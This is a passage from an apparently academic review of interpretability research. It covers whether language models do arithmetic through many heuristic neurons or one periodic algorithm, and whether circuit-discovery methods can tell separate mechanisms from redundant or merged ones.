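Dreyer and colleagues check their relevance scores with feature deletion. They set the highest-scoring features to a baseline value one after another and measure how much confidence the network loses. This tests whether the scores identify features that matter. A test for separate strategies would instead delete the concepts typical of one prototype and check whether predictions close to the class's other prototypes still hold.

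## Arithmetic in language models: many heuristics or one algorithm

Arithmetic allows sharper tests than photographs do, because an experimenter can list every problem and knows the right answer to each. It is also a classification task. A language model that completes "226 - 68 =" scores every token it could write next, and in the Llama 3 models each whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. The model could choose among these classes by using one procedure that works for any two numbers, such as column subtraction, or by combining many rules of thumb that each cover only some problems.

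Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic using rules of thumb, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. To find each model's arithmetic circuit, they used only problems that the model answered correctly.

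### Finding the neurons that produce an answer

Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on "226 - 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with its value on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. Their measure averages the two relative changes:

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

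Here P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. If 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the final position, the equals sign. The MLP layers, blocks of hidden neurons that follow each attention step, then produce the answer there. A linear classifier trained to predict the answer from the activations succeeded only at that position, and only from about halfway through the model's 32 layers.

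Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 for this circuit. By operator, it is 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division, which average 0.95. Faithfulness is based on the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, so it is different from accuracy. For example, if the correct answer scores 19, a wrong one scores 20, and the ratio is 0.5 in the ablated model, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9, although the model gives the wrong answer.

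For each operator, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 later MLP layers was enough for high faithfulness. This is about 1.5 per cent of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in total. The sets for different operators overlapped by 54 per cent on average, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. For sets of equal size, this means two operators share about 70 per cent of their neurons.

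### Heuristic neurons and their combined scores

Each neuron in an MLP layer has an activation that depends on the prompt. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the model's running computation. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B activates strongly on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =", it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of about 30 other numbers.

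Nikankin and colleagues sorted such neurons into types. Some respond when a number in the problem or its answer lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder, or matches a digit pattern such as "ends in 8". Others respond when the two numbers are equal, and some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated answers. A neuron that responds to only one of the two numbers cannot favour the right answer directly, but it often supplies information to later layers.

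To test a neuron against a heuristic, they count the problems that fit the heuristic and take the same number of problems on which the neuron activates most strongly. If 1,000 problems fit the heuristic, for example, the neuron matches when at least 60 per cent of its top 1,000 problems are among them. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator match at least one heuristic.

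The threshold of 0.6 is strict for narrow heuristics but lenient for broad ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on parity would still overlap with that heuristic by about 0.5. Each neuron is also compared with many heuristics. The remainder heuristics alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, and each can apply to the first number, the second number or the answer. Nikankin and colleagues chose 0.6 after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds produced.

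Rules with limited ranges can together single out one answer, as a simplified example shows. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 - 68 =" and each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern. One pattern is a range taken from the real neuron, and the other two are invented examples of the types.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 4 when divided by 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
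| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 165 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neurons identify 158 only when their contributions are added together. Each answer therefore comes from several overlapping heuristics. In an activation region, by contrast, a single local linear classifier gives the whole answer, as a single expert was meant to do in the 1991 mixtures of experts.

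The output of any MLP layer is a sum of its neurons' contributions, whatever the neurons respond to, so the summing is not itself a discovery. The empirical claim is that the important neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and that these patterns account for the answer.

### Removing one heuristic at a time

Nikankin and colleagues tested that claim by ablation. For each heuristic, they set all its neurons to zero and retested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly before. For example, "226 - 68 =" fits the heuristic "the first number is even". Accuracy usually fell more on the fitting problems. The average drop was 29 per cent, from a starting accuracy of 95 per cent, so the model still answered most problems correctly without the heuristic. The researchers attribute this to some neurons failing to respond to problems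 that fit their pattern, and to other heuristics still supporting the right answer.

In another experiment, the researchers started with a problem, identified every heuristic it fits, and ablated the neurons that best match those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics the problem does not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

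Part of this contrast follows from how neurons are labeled and ablated. A neuron's label depends on which problems activate it most, and setting a neuron to zero has little effect on a problem where it was already near zero. The ablations confirm that active neurons contribute to the answer. They are weaker evidence that each heuristic is a separate rule, because the neurons of a single algorithm could also be active on different problems.

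Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched the patterns of more heuristic neurons on average, so the model did not lack relevant heuristics. But together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The paper contrasts these errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, although an algorithm running on imprecise internal values would also make mistakes.

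### A single algorithm for modular addition

The clearest evidence for one algorithm comes from small networks trained on a single task. One such task is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number. Clock arithmetic works this way, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers solve this task by converting addition into rotation. They supported this by analysing weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies.

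With 113 as the divisor, the network represents a as a point on a circle, using cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same for b. It then combines the two angles using standard identities:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

Finally, each possible answer c receives the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

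With only one circle, the correct answer scores barely higher than some wrong answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also score highly. At frequency 1, an answer that is one too high scores cos(2π/113) = 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.367. Another wrong answer may score highly at frequency 35, but only the correct one scores 1 on every circle. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to eight frequencies.

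The same formulas apply to all 12,769 pairs of inputs, so this is a global rule, but the neurons that carry it out can be highly specialised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that each neuron in a trained network had a single frequency. Such a neuron responds periodically as the inputs change, so someone who examined it alone might describe it as a remainder heuristic.

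Networks can also mix memorised answers with a general algorithm during training. Nanda and colleagues divide training into a phase of memorisation, a phase in which the algorithm forms, and a final phase in which the memorising components disappear. But in Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a replacement between training step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and step 143,000. On average across checkpoints, 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution already came from the neurons that implemented heuristics at the end.

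Small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) named the rotation method "Clock" and reported a second method, "Pizza", in some transformers. In one analysis of Pizza, the network obtains the cosine of half the combined angle, and its MLP layer then converts this to the cosine of the full angle. Training settings can determine which method a network learns. Each method uses a single computation for all inputs.

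### Number helices in pretrained models

A language model trained on general text has no obvious reason to learn modular addition, but it may use the same geometry for ordinary sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the internal representation of a number a with nine values, which are a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they call a line combined with several circles a generalised helix. The terms with period 10 track the last digit, and those with period 2 track whether the number is even.

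To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix approximation of the correct number's activation. This raised the correct answer's score by as much as 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. An approximation from the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the first number raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of the information about the number that the model needs for addition.

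Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads move the helices for a and b to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into scores for the answer tokens. They also fitted periodic functions to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons. Replacing those inputs with the fitted values preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the real ones.

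"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not establish that the models use the Clock algorithm, because it could not isolate how GPT-J turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. It only hypothesises that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer than in the other models, and the paper concludes that Clock could be one method among several. The helix also did worse than the nine-direction comparison on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

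GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, but under very different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to the prompt and used numbers below 100, and GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of sums correctly. Nikankin and colleagues gave no instructions and used numbers up to 300, and GPT-J answered 23 per cent correctly. Some of the difference between the two accounts could come from this choice of problems.

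### Approximate size and last digit in parallel

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to give "near 92". The other finds the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

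This could be called a set of heuristics, because each path uses features that cover only some numbers, or an algorithm, because the paths divide the work in the same way for many sums. When asked, Claude described a different method, which was to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

The feature for "6 plus 9" covers only one pair of last digits, but it transfers across very different contexts. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ended in 9, gives the year to be predicted, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

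### Heuristic neurons as parts of an algorithm

A global representation can produce neurons that look like local rules. Let r be the result of a sum, and suppose the network represents it on a circle of period 10. A hidden neuron could compute

max(0, cos(2π(r − 8)/10) − 0.85).

The cosine is 1 when r ends in 8 and 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, so the neuron is on only for results that end in 8. It therefore scores perfectly as a digit-pattern heuristic on the overlap test. But its input is a circular representation of every sum, and nine similar neurons could detect the other final digits.

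Many heuristic neurons respond to the result. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same classification to Llama-3-8B neurons that were important for sums written in symbols, as word problems and as computer code. For addition in symbols, 1,813 of 2,304 heuristic labels (79 per cent) described the result alone, and the rest described the numbers being added. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 must receive information about the sum's last digit, and naming the heuristic does not explain where that information comes from.

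The labels are also imprecise. Only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons received the same set of labels in all three formats, averaged over the four operators, and 53.9 per cent did for addition. Even so, when the model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction. Since the copied activations came from the same problem, they may have carried the right answer. The result shows that later steps can use these neurons' output in each format tested, but not how the neurons compute the answer.

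The most detailed evidence that periodic neurons belong to one algorithm comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model apparently treated August as 8, computed 8 + 6 = 14, and converted 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of 12 on which it represents months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114.

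They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Keeping them and removing the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers but not months or weekdays.

One neuron in the period-5 cluster combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Alone, it looks like a heuristic for a few combinations of hour and offset, but each neuron in the cluster also contributes an arrow on the circle of period 5, and the neuron's activation determines the arrow's length. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows add up to the direction for 22, which leaves a remainder of 2. The other clusters add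 arrows in the same way on their own circles.

Ablating a whole cluster can help distinguish such a component from a local rule, because removing a local rule should harm only its own group of problems. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answers to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. This damage is expected if an algorithm loses its information about odd and even numbers, rather than if the model loses the rule for one group of sums.

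The two accounts are therefore compatible as descriptions of the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues describe what each neuron responds to, while Feucht and colleagues describe what groups of neurons compute together. They disagree about whether the heuristics are unrelated. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters are evidence that the heuristics are related, because their neurons fit a common scheme with a much shorter description than a list of separate rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that its own account, based on combinations of heuristics, does not uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

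The case for one algorithm is far from complete. The 28 neurons probably leave out some with long periods, because keeping only those 28 caused errors mostly when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues had to set the signals to ten times their natural strength to steer the model's answers through the circles, which suggests that other information also influences the result. They did not study subtraction, multiplication or division, where heuristics could matter more.

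There is even less evidence about newer models. Both 2026 studies of addition neurons used Llama 3 models, which represent each number up to 999 as a single token and had to answer without writing out any steps. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, need further computation to combine them, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing such models might lead to different conclusions.

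## Whether one task uses one circuit or several

In the study of addition by Feucht and colleagues, neurons that looked like separate heuristics fitted a common scheme. Whole circuits raise a similar question. A model might handle every example of a task with the same components, as researchers often imply when they speak of "the circuit" for a task, or it might use several circuits, each for some of the inputs. If it used several, those circuits would be candidates for local rules. The usual method of finding circuits cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it returns a single circuit in either case.

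### How averaging produces a single circuit

Circuit discovery treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes when the earlier one's output feeds into the later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. The common procedure that Rai and colleagues describe first gives every edge an attribution score on each example, an estimate of how much ablating that edge would change the output. It then averages each edge's scores over the examples and keeps the highest-ranked edges, usually the fewest needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.8.

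Averaging edge scores over a task's examples can merge two mechanisms into one circuit or leave out the rarer one. Suppose that half the examples depend on edge A and the other half on edge B, with a score of 1 for the edge they use and 0 for the other. A third edge, C, scores 0.2 on every example. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so a circuit made of the two edges with the highest averages contains A and B. The averages would be the same if every example used A and B together, with a score of 0.5 for each. If only a tenth of the examples depended on B and the rest on A, B's average would be 0.1, and the circuit would contain A and C instead.

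### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues showed the merging by deliberately mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, the box task on which their addition circuit had failed. In that task, the model receives a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and outputs the contents of a particular box. They used 600 examples to find each circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5 per cent of the model's edges.

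| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture does well on both. Its edges suggest that it combines the two circuits rather than using a third mechanism that serves both tasks. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it covered two separate computations.

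The merging does not always happen. The results above come from EAP-IG, an attribution method that estimates an edge's effect from gradients at several points between the original prompt and an altered one. With EAP, a cruder method that uses a single gradient, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. EAP reproduced the merging in seven of the nine pairs of tasks. High faithfulness is still compatible with several mechanisms, even if a given mixture may not produce a merged circuit.

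### Transfer between variants of one task

Addition and entity binding are different tasks, so it is unsurprising that they use separate circuits. Rai and colleagues next looked for differences within a task. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity of the prompts, their wording or the kind of names in them. The tasks were addition, entity binding, sequence completion and indirect object identification. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list. In indirect object identification, it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

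For each pair of variants i and j, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. The shortfall in transferring circuit i to variant j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the two circuits, and Dⱼ is the test set of variant j. A transfer fails if Δ exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts and recorded how far apart a circuit's scores on the two were. The floor is the difference that only 5 per cent of such comparisons exceeded, and the larger of the two variants' floors applies. The table counts the outcomes for 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

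| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion showed no sign of separate mechanisms in any of the three models.

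The seven pairs in the last column are the best candidates for distinct mechanisms. In each of the three models, one pair was the change from personal names to labels such as "Person X". The three pairs in entity binding all involved the last item in a list of eight. A transfer can count as a failure here even when the circuit still works. In 13 of the 14 transfers between these pairs, the borrowed circuit had a faithfulness above 0.5. Qwen's circuit for the eighth item scored 0.96 on questions about the third item, which counts as a failure because the third item's own circuit scored 1.08. (A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.) The eighth item's circuit scored at least 0.86 on all eight positions. These differences are much smaller than the difference between addition and entity binding.

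### Why one-way transfer is ambiguous

The largest group, 86 pairs, transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may be distinct but overlap. Their detailed results are also consistent with a third explanation, that one of the circuits could be poor.

Two cases from entity binding in Qwen show the difference. The circuit for the first item in a list of eight scored 0.80 on its own questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The circuit for lists of three items scored 0.41 on its own lists and 0.44 on lists of eight, but this transfer still counts as a failure because the circuit for lists of eight scored 1.06 on those lists. Transfer in the opposite direction succeeded in both cases, so both count as one-way. Only the first case suggests that the rule is local, because the circuit's score dropped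 on the new questions.

The noise floor does not remove this problem. It measures how a fixed circuit's score varies with the choice of test prompts, not how much the circuit would change if the researchers repeated the search with new examples from the same variant.

### Grouping the examples first

Since averaging is what merges mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before averaging. Their method, DCD-Cluster, has four steps:

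1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each example.
2. For each example, list the smallest set of edges that holds 99 per cent of the total attribution.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers and group the examples with k-means.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group in the usual way.

The idea resembles the clustering of relevance maps for photographs, with edges in place of pixels. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples of a single task, although the method had no task labels. The circuits were also largely task-specific. In GPT-2, for instance, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters were highly faithful on sequence completion but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all prompts about indirect objects. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks.

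Within a task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants, with 87 to 100 per cent of examples falling into clusters dominated by one variant. Random assignment would give 50 per cent. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

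Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters in these tests to the number of variants, which they knew in advance, because the automatic rule for choosing it split the examples too finely. That rule gave a median of ten clusters where there were two or three variants.

Clustering can also separate examples whose circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, 199 of 200 prompts from the simplest form of sequence completion formed their own cluster, yet the circuits for the simplest form and the longer forms worked on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism, to be tested by measuring the faithfulness of its circuit. They also note that the clusters can be no better than the attribution scores they are built from.

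### Different circuits for rare and common words

If examples with interchangeable circuits can still form separate clusters, circuits that look different may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. In its copying task, the model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

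They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The models were five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found one circuit for each combination of model, condition and prompt set, with three fresh prompt sets per condition, for a total of 75 circuits. Their discovery method, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's signal with the signal from an altered prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes.

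In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. This difference is statistically clear but much smaller than the variation between repeated searches in a single band. The share of a circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 73.7 per cent in the smallest model to 27.2 per cent in the largest. Edge comparisons alone might suggest that larger models have more specialised circuits.

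Transfer tests, however, suggested that the circuits differ little in function. In the largest model, circuits reached an average accuracy of 0.88 on their own condition and 0.86 on the others. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.03 in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call a difference in structure without a matching difference in function "phantom specialization".

A core of edges shared by most of the five conditions accounts for the transfer. The strict core, which contains only edges found in all five, kept just 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits.

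Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each condition's "band-specific" edges to the strict core. The gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the condition the edges came from. In all five models, the average gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits. This suggests that several conditions shared many of the added edges, which makes the result less informative than it seems.

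Another test copied activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words, in both directions. Copying the final position's activation at the best layer made the model give the source prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time in models with more than 70 million parameters. The best layer was late in the network, where the activation may already contain the answer. Rare and common words evidently share a format for the answer at that stage, but the test provides less evidence about the steps that produced it.

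### Testing edges instead of whole components

These results depend on a strict form of ablation. If an attention head has 20 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two of them, an edge-level test keeps those two and ablates the other 18. A source-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider standard practice, keeps all 20 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Testing at the source level can make an incomplete circuit look complete. In the largest model, the strict core's accuracy was about 0.12 in the edge-level test and 0.85 higher in the source-level test. In the smallest model, the increase was 0.22. A transfer test at the source level would therefore be much easier to pass, and it would hide that the strict core needs other edges to do the task.

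### A network with two known mechanisms

Broad transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect separate mechanisms. To check whether they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

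Seven of ten networks learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but preserved the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These ablations established, before any search for circuits, that the six networks had two mechanisms that an experimenter could remove separately.

| Comparison of circuits | Overlap of edges | Accuracy after transfer |
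|---|---|---|
| Same rule, repeated search | 0.789 | About 0.999 |
| Different rules | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The accuracy test had two possible answers, one from each rule, so 0.577 is not far above guessing. The overlap between rules was close to the 0.141 expected from the circuits' sizes alone. The procedure can therefore find local rules when they exist in this form. These small networks meet all three conditions for a strong form of the hypothesis: the first token divides the inputs, each circuit largely fails on the other group, and an experimenter can disable either rule while preserving the other. They meet them because the task required two unrelated computations, so the results are evidence about the procedure, not about what ordinary training produces.

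Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control has limits. It does not show that the procedure would detect competing mechanisms in a large pretrained model, where the separation may be less clean. ACDC also keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so the transfer test could miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions. The main experiments cover one family of models and one kind of input variation.

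A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number is closer to the verb than the subject is. Circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands. Only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for circuits on their own band, a difference of 0.019 in accuracy.

### Why several circuits can fit equally well

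Different circuits can do the same thing if a network is redundant. Suppose a network has two paths, A and B, and each is enough to give the right answer on every input. If a search tests A first, deleting it changes nothing, so the search removes A. B is then essential and stays. A search that tests B first keeps A instead. The two resulting circuits share no edges, but both are fully faithful on every input. Ablating either path alone in the complete network has no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither path matters.

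Tiny differences in the examples can decide which of several adequate edges a real search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked the edges with a second attribution method. Edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition ranked at or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while edges from the strict core ranked well inside it. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the one-condition edges were also unstable, appearing in just one of three repeated searches.

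Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found two subnetworks that both had perfect accuracy on indirect object identification but overlapped by only 4.1 per cent. They argue that much of the literature assumes, without testing, that each function has one nearly unique mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many circuits that reproduced the same function without error.

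If circuits A and B both work on every input, having both does not make the network a collection of local classifiers, in which each circuit would handle only some inputs. Low edge overlap cannot distinguish specialized circuits from redundant ones, because both can produce it.

It is also unclear how much of the redundancy belongs to the model. The 75 circuits show that repeated searches give different edges and that different sets of edges can be equally good, but not that a model contains several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that showing this would require ablating multiple circuits in a targeted way.

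### What the two studies count as a different mechanism

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they changed different things. Rai and colleagues changed the position of the item, the length of the list and the type of name, any of which could require the model to do something different. Bayat Makou and colleagues made a change that doesn't affect the operation the model must perform. A model could use one mechanism for rare and common words but two for the first and last items in a list.

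The studies agree on copying, the one kind of task they share. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. So the disagreement is more about how readily a researcher should infer separate mechanisms from separate circuits than about any particular task.

They also set different standards for that inference. Rai and colleagues require both transfers to fall short by more than the noise floor, which can be as little as a few percentage points. They also compare edges, but even the seven pairs that failed in both directions had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by 0.58, and two random circuits would overlap by 0.026. Bayat Makou and colleagues look for a consistent advantage on a circuit's own inputs and regard differences in edges alone as insufficient. Their copying circuits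 had a small advantage of this kind, but it was statistically reliable only under their main form of ablation and not under two others, and they treat it as a by-product of the ablation. However, the two other ablations greatly weakened some of the circuits, so those tests were less able to detect a small effect.

In both studies, circuits transferred better in one direction than in the other. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on the more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more edges, including most of those in the circuits for common words. In the agreement task, circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four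 of five models, which is consistent with this explanation. Size cannot explain the difference that Rai and colleagues found, because they gave every circuit the same share of a model's edges, but the quality of the individual circuits might.

Repeating each search several times would help distinguish these possibilities. If a circuit fails on another variant, but repeated searches on its own variant all find circuits that work on that original variant, the failure probably reflects the mechanism. The failure may not reflect the mechanism if the repeated circuits also vary widely on their own variant.

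### Shared components with different signals

Successful transfer can also mislead, because a circuit specifies which components communicate but not what signals they send. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used their method, ACC++, to trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without ablation. The method also identifies the low-dimensional signals that cause attention heads to attend where they do.

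For indirect object identification, the circuits for individual prompts formed well-defined clusters. The same heads received systematically different signals for prompts in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct ways of identifying the right name. In an invented example, a head that copies "Mary" might receive a signal for "the name that occurs only once" in one cluster and "the name that came first" in another. A circuit made of whole heads could still transfer perfectly between clusters, because keeping a head keeps every signal it can carry.

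Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they posed the task in four languages. The models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether circuits from one family of prompts work on another, so the different signals do not show that each rule fails outside its own family. Their own experiments tested transfer but not the features inside each component.

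The reverse arrangement, with different components and similar functions, appears in models that process both pictures and text. Rai and colleagues report that *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that such models use largely separate circuits to answer questions about pictures and about text, although the circuits do relatively similar things. Each circuit could be necessary for its own kind of input and still carry out much the same rule as the other.

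## Splitting a trained network into separate classifiers

If a network consists of local classifiers that work independently, it should be possible to separate them. Some researchers have tried to divide a whole trained network into separate classifiers instead of searching for one circuit at a time. In most of these splits, every part contributes to every answer, so the parts resemble an ensemble more than a set of local classifiers that each handle their own region of the input space.

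### Paths through a residual network

A residual network is an image classifier made of blocks with skip connections, so each block adds a correction f(y) to its input y. With two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

In a residual network, information can pass through each block or around it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, point out that n blocks therefore give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. To test whether these paths depend on one another, they deleted blocks from trained networks. Deleting a block leaves its skip connection in place and removes the half of the paths that run through the block.

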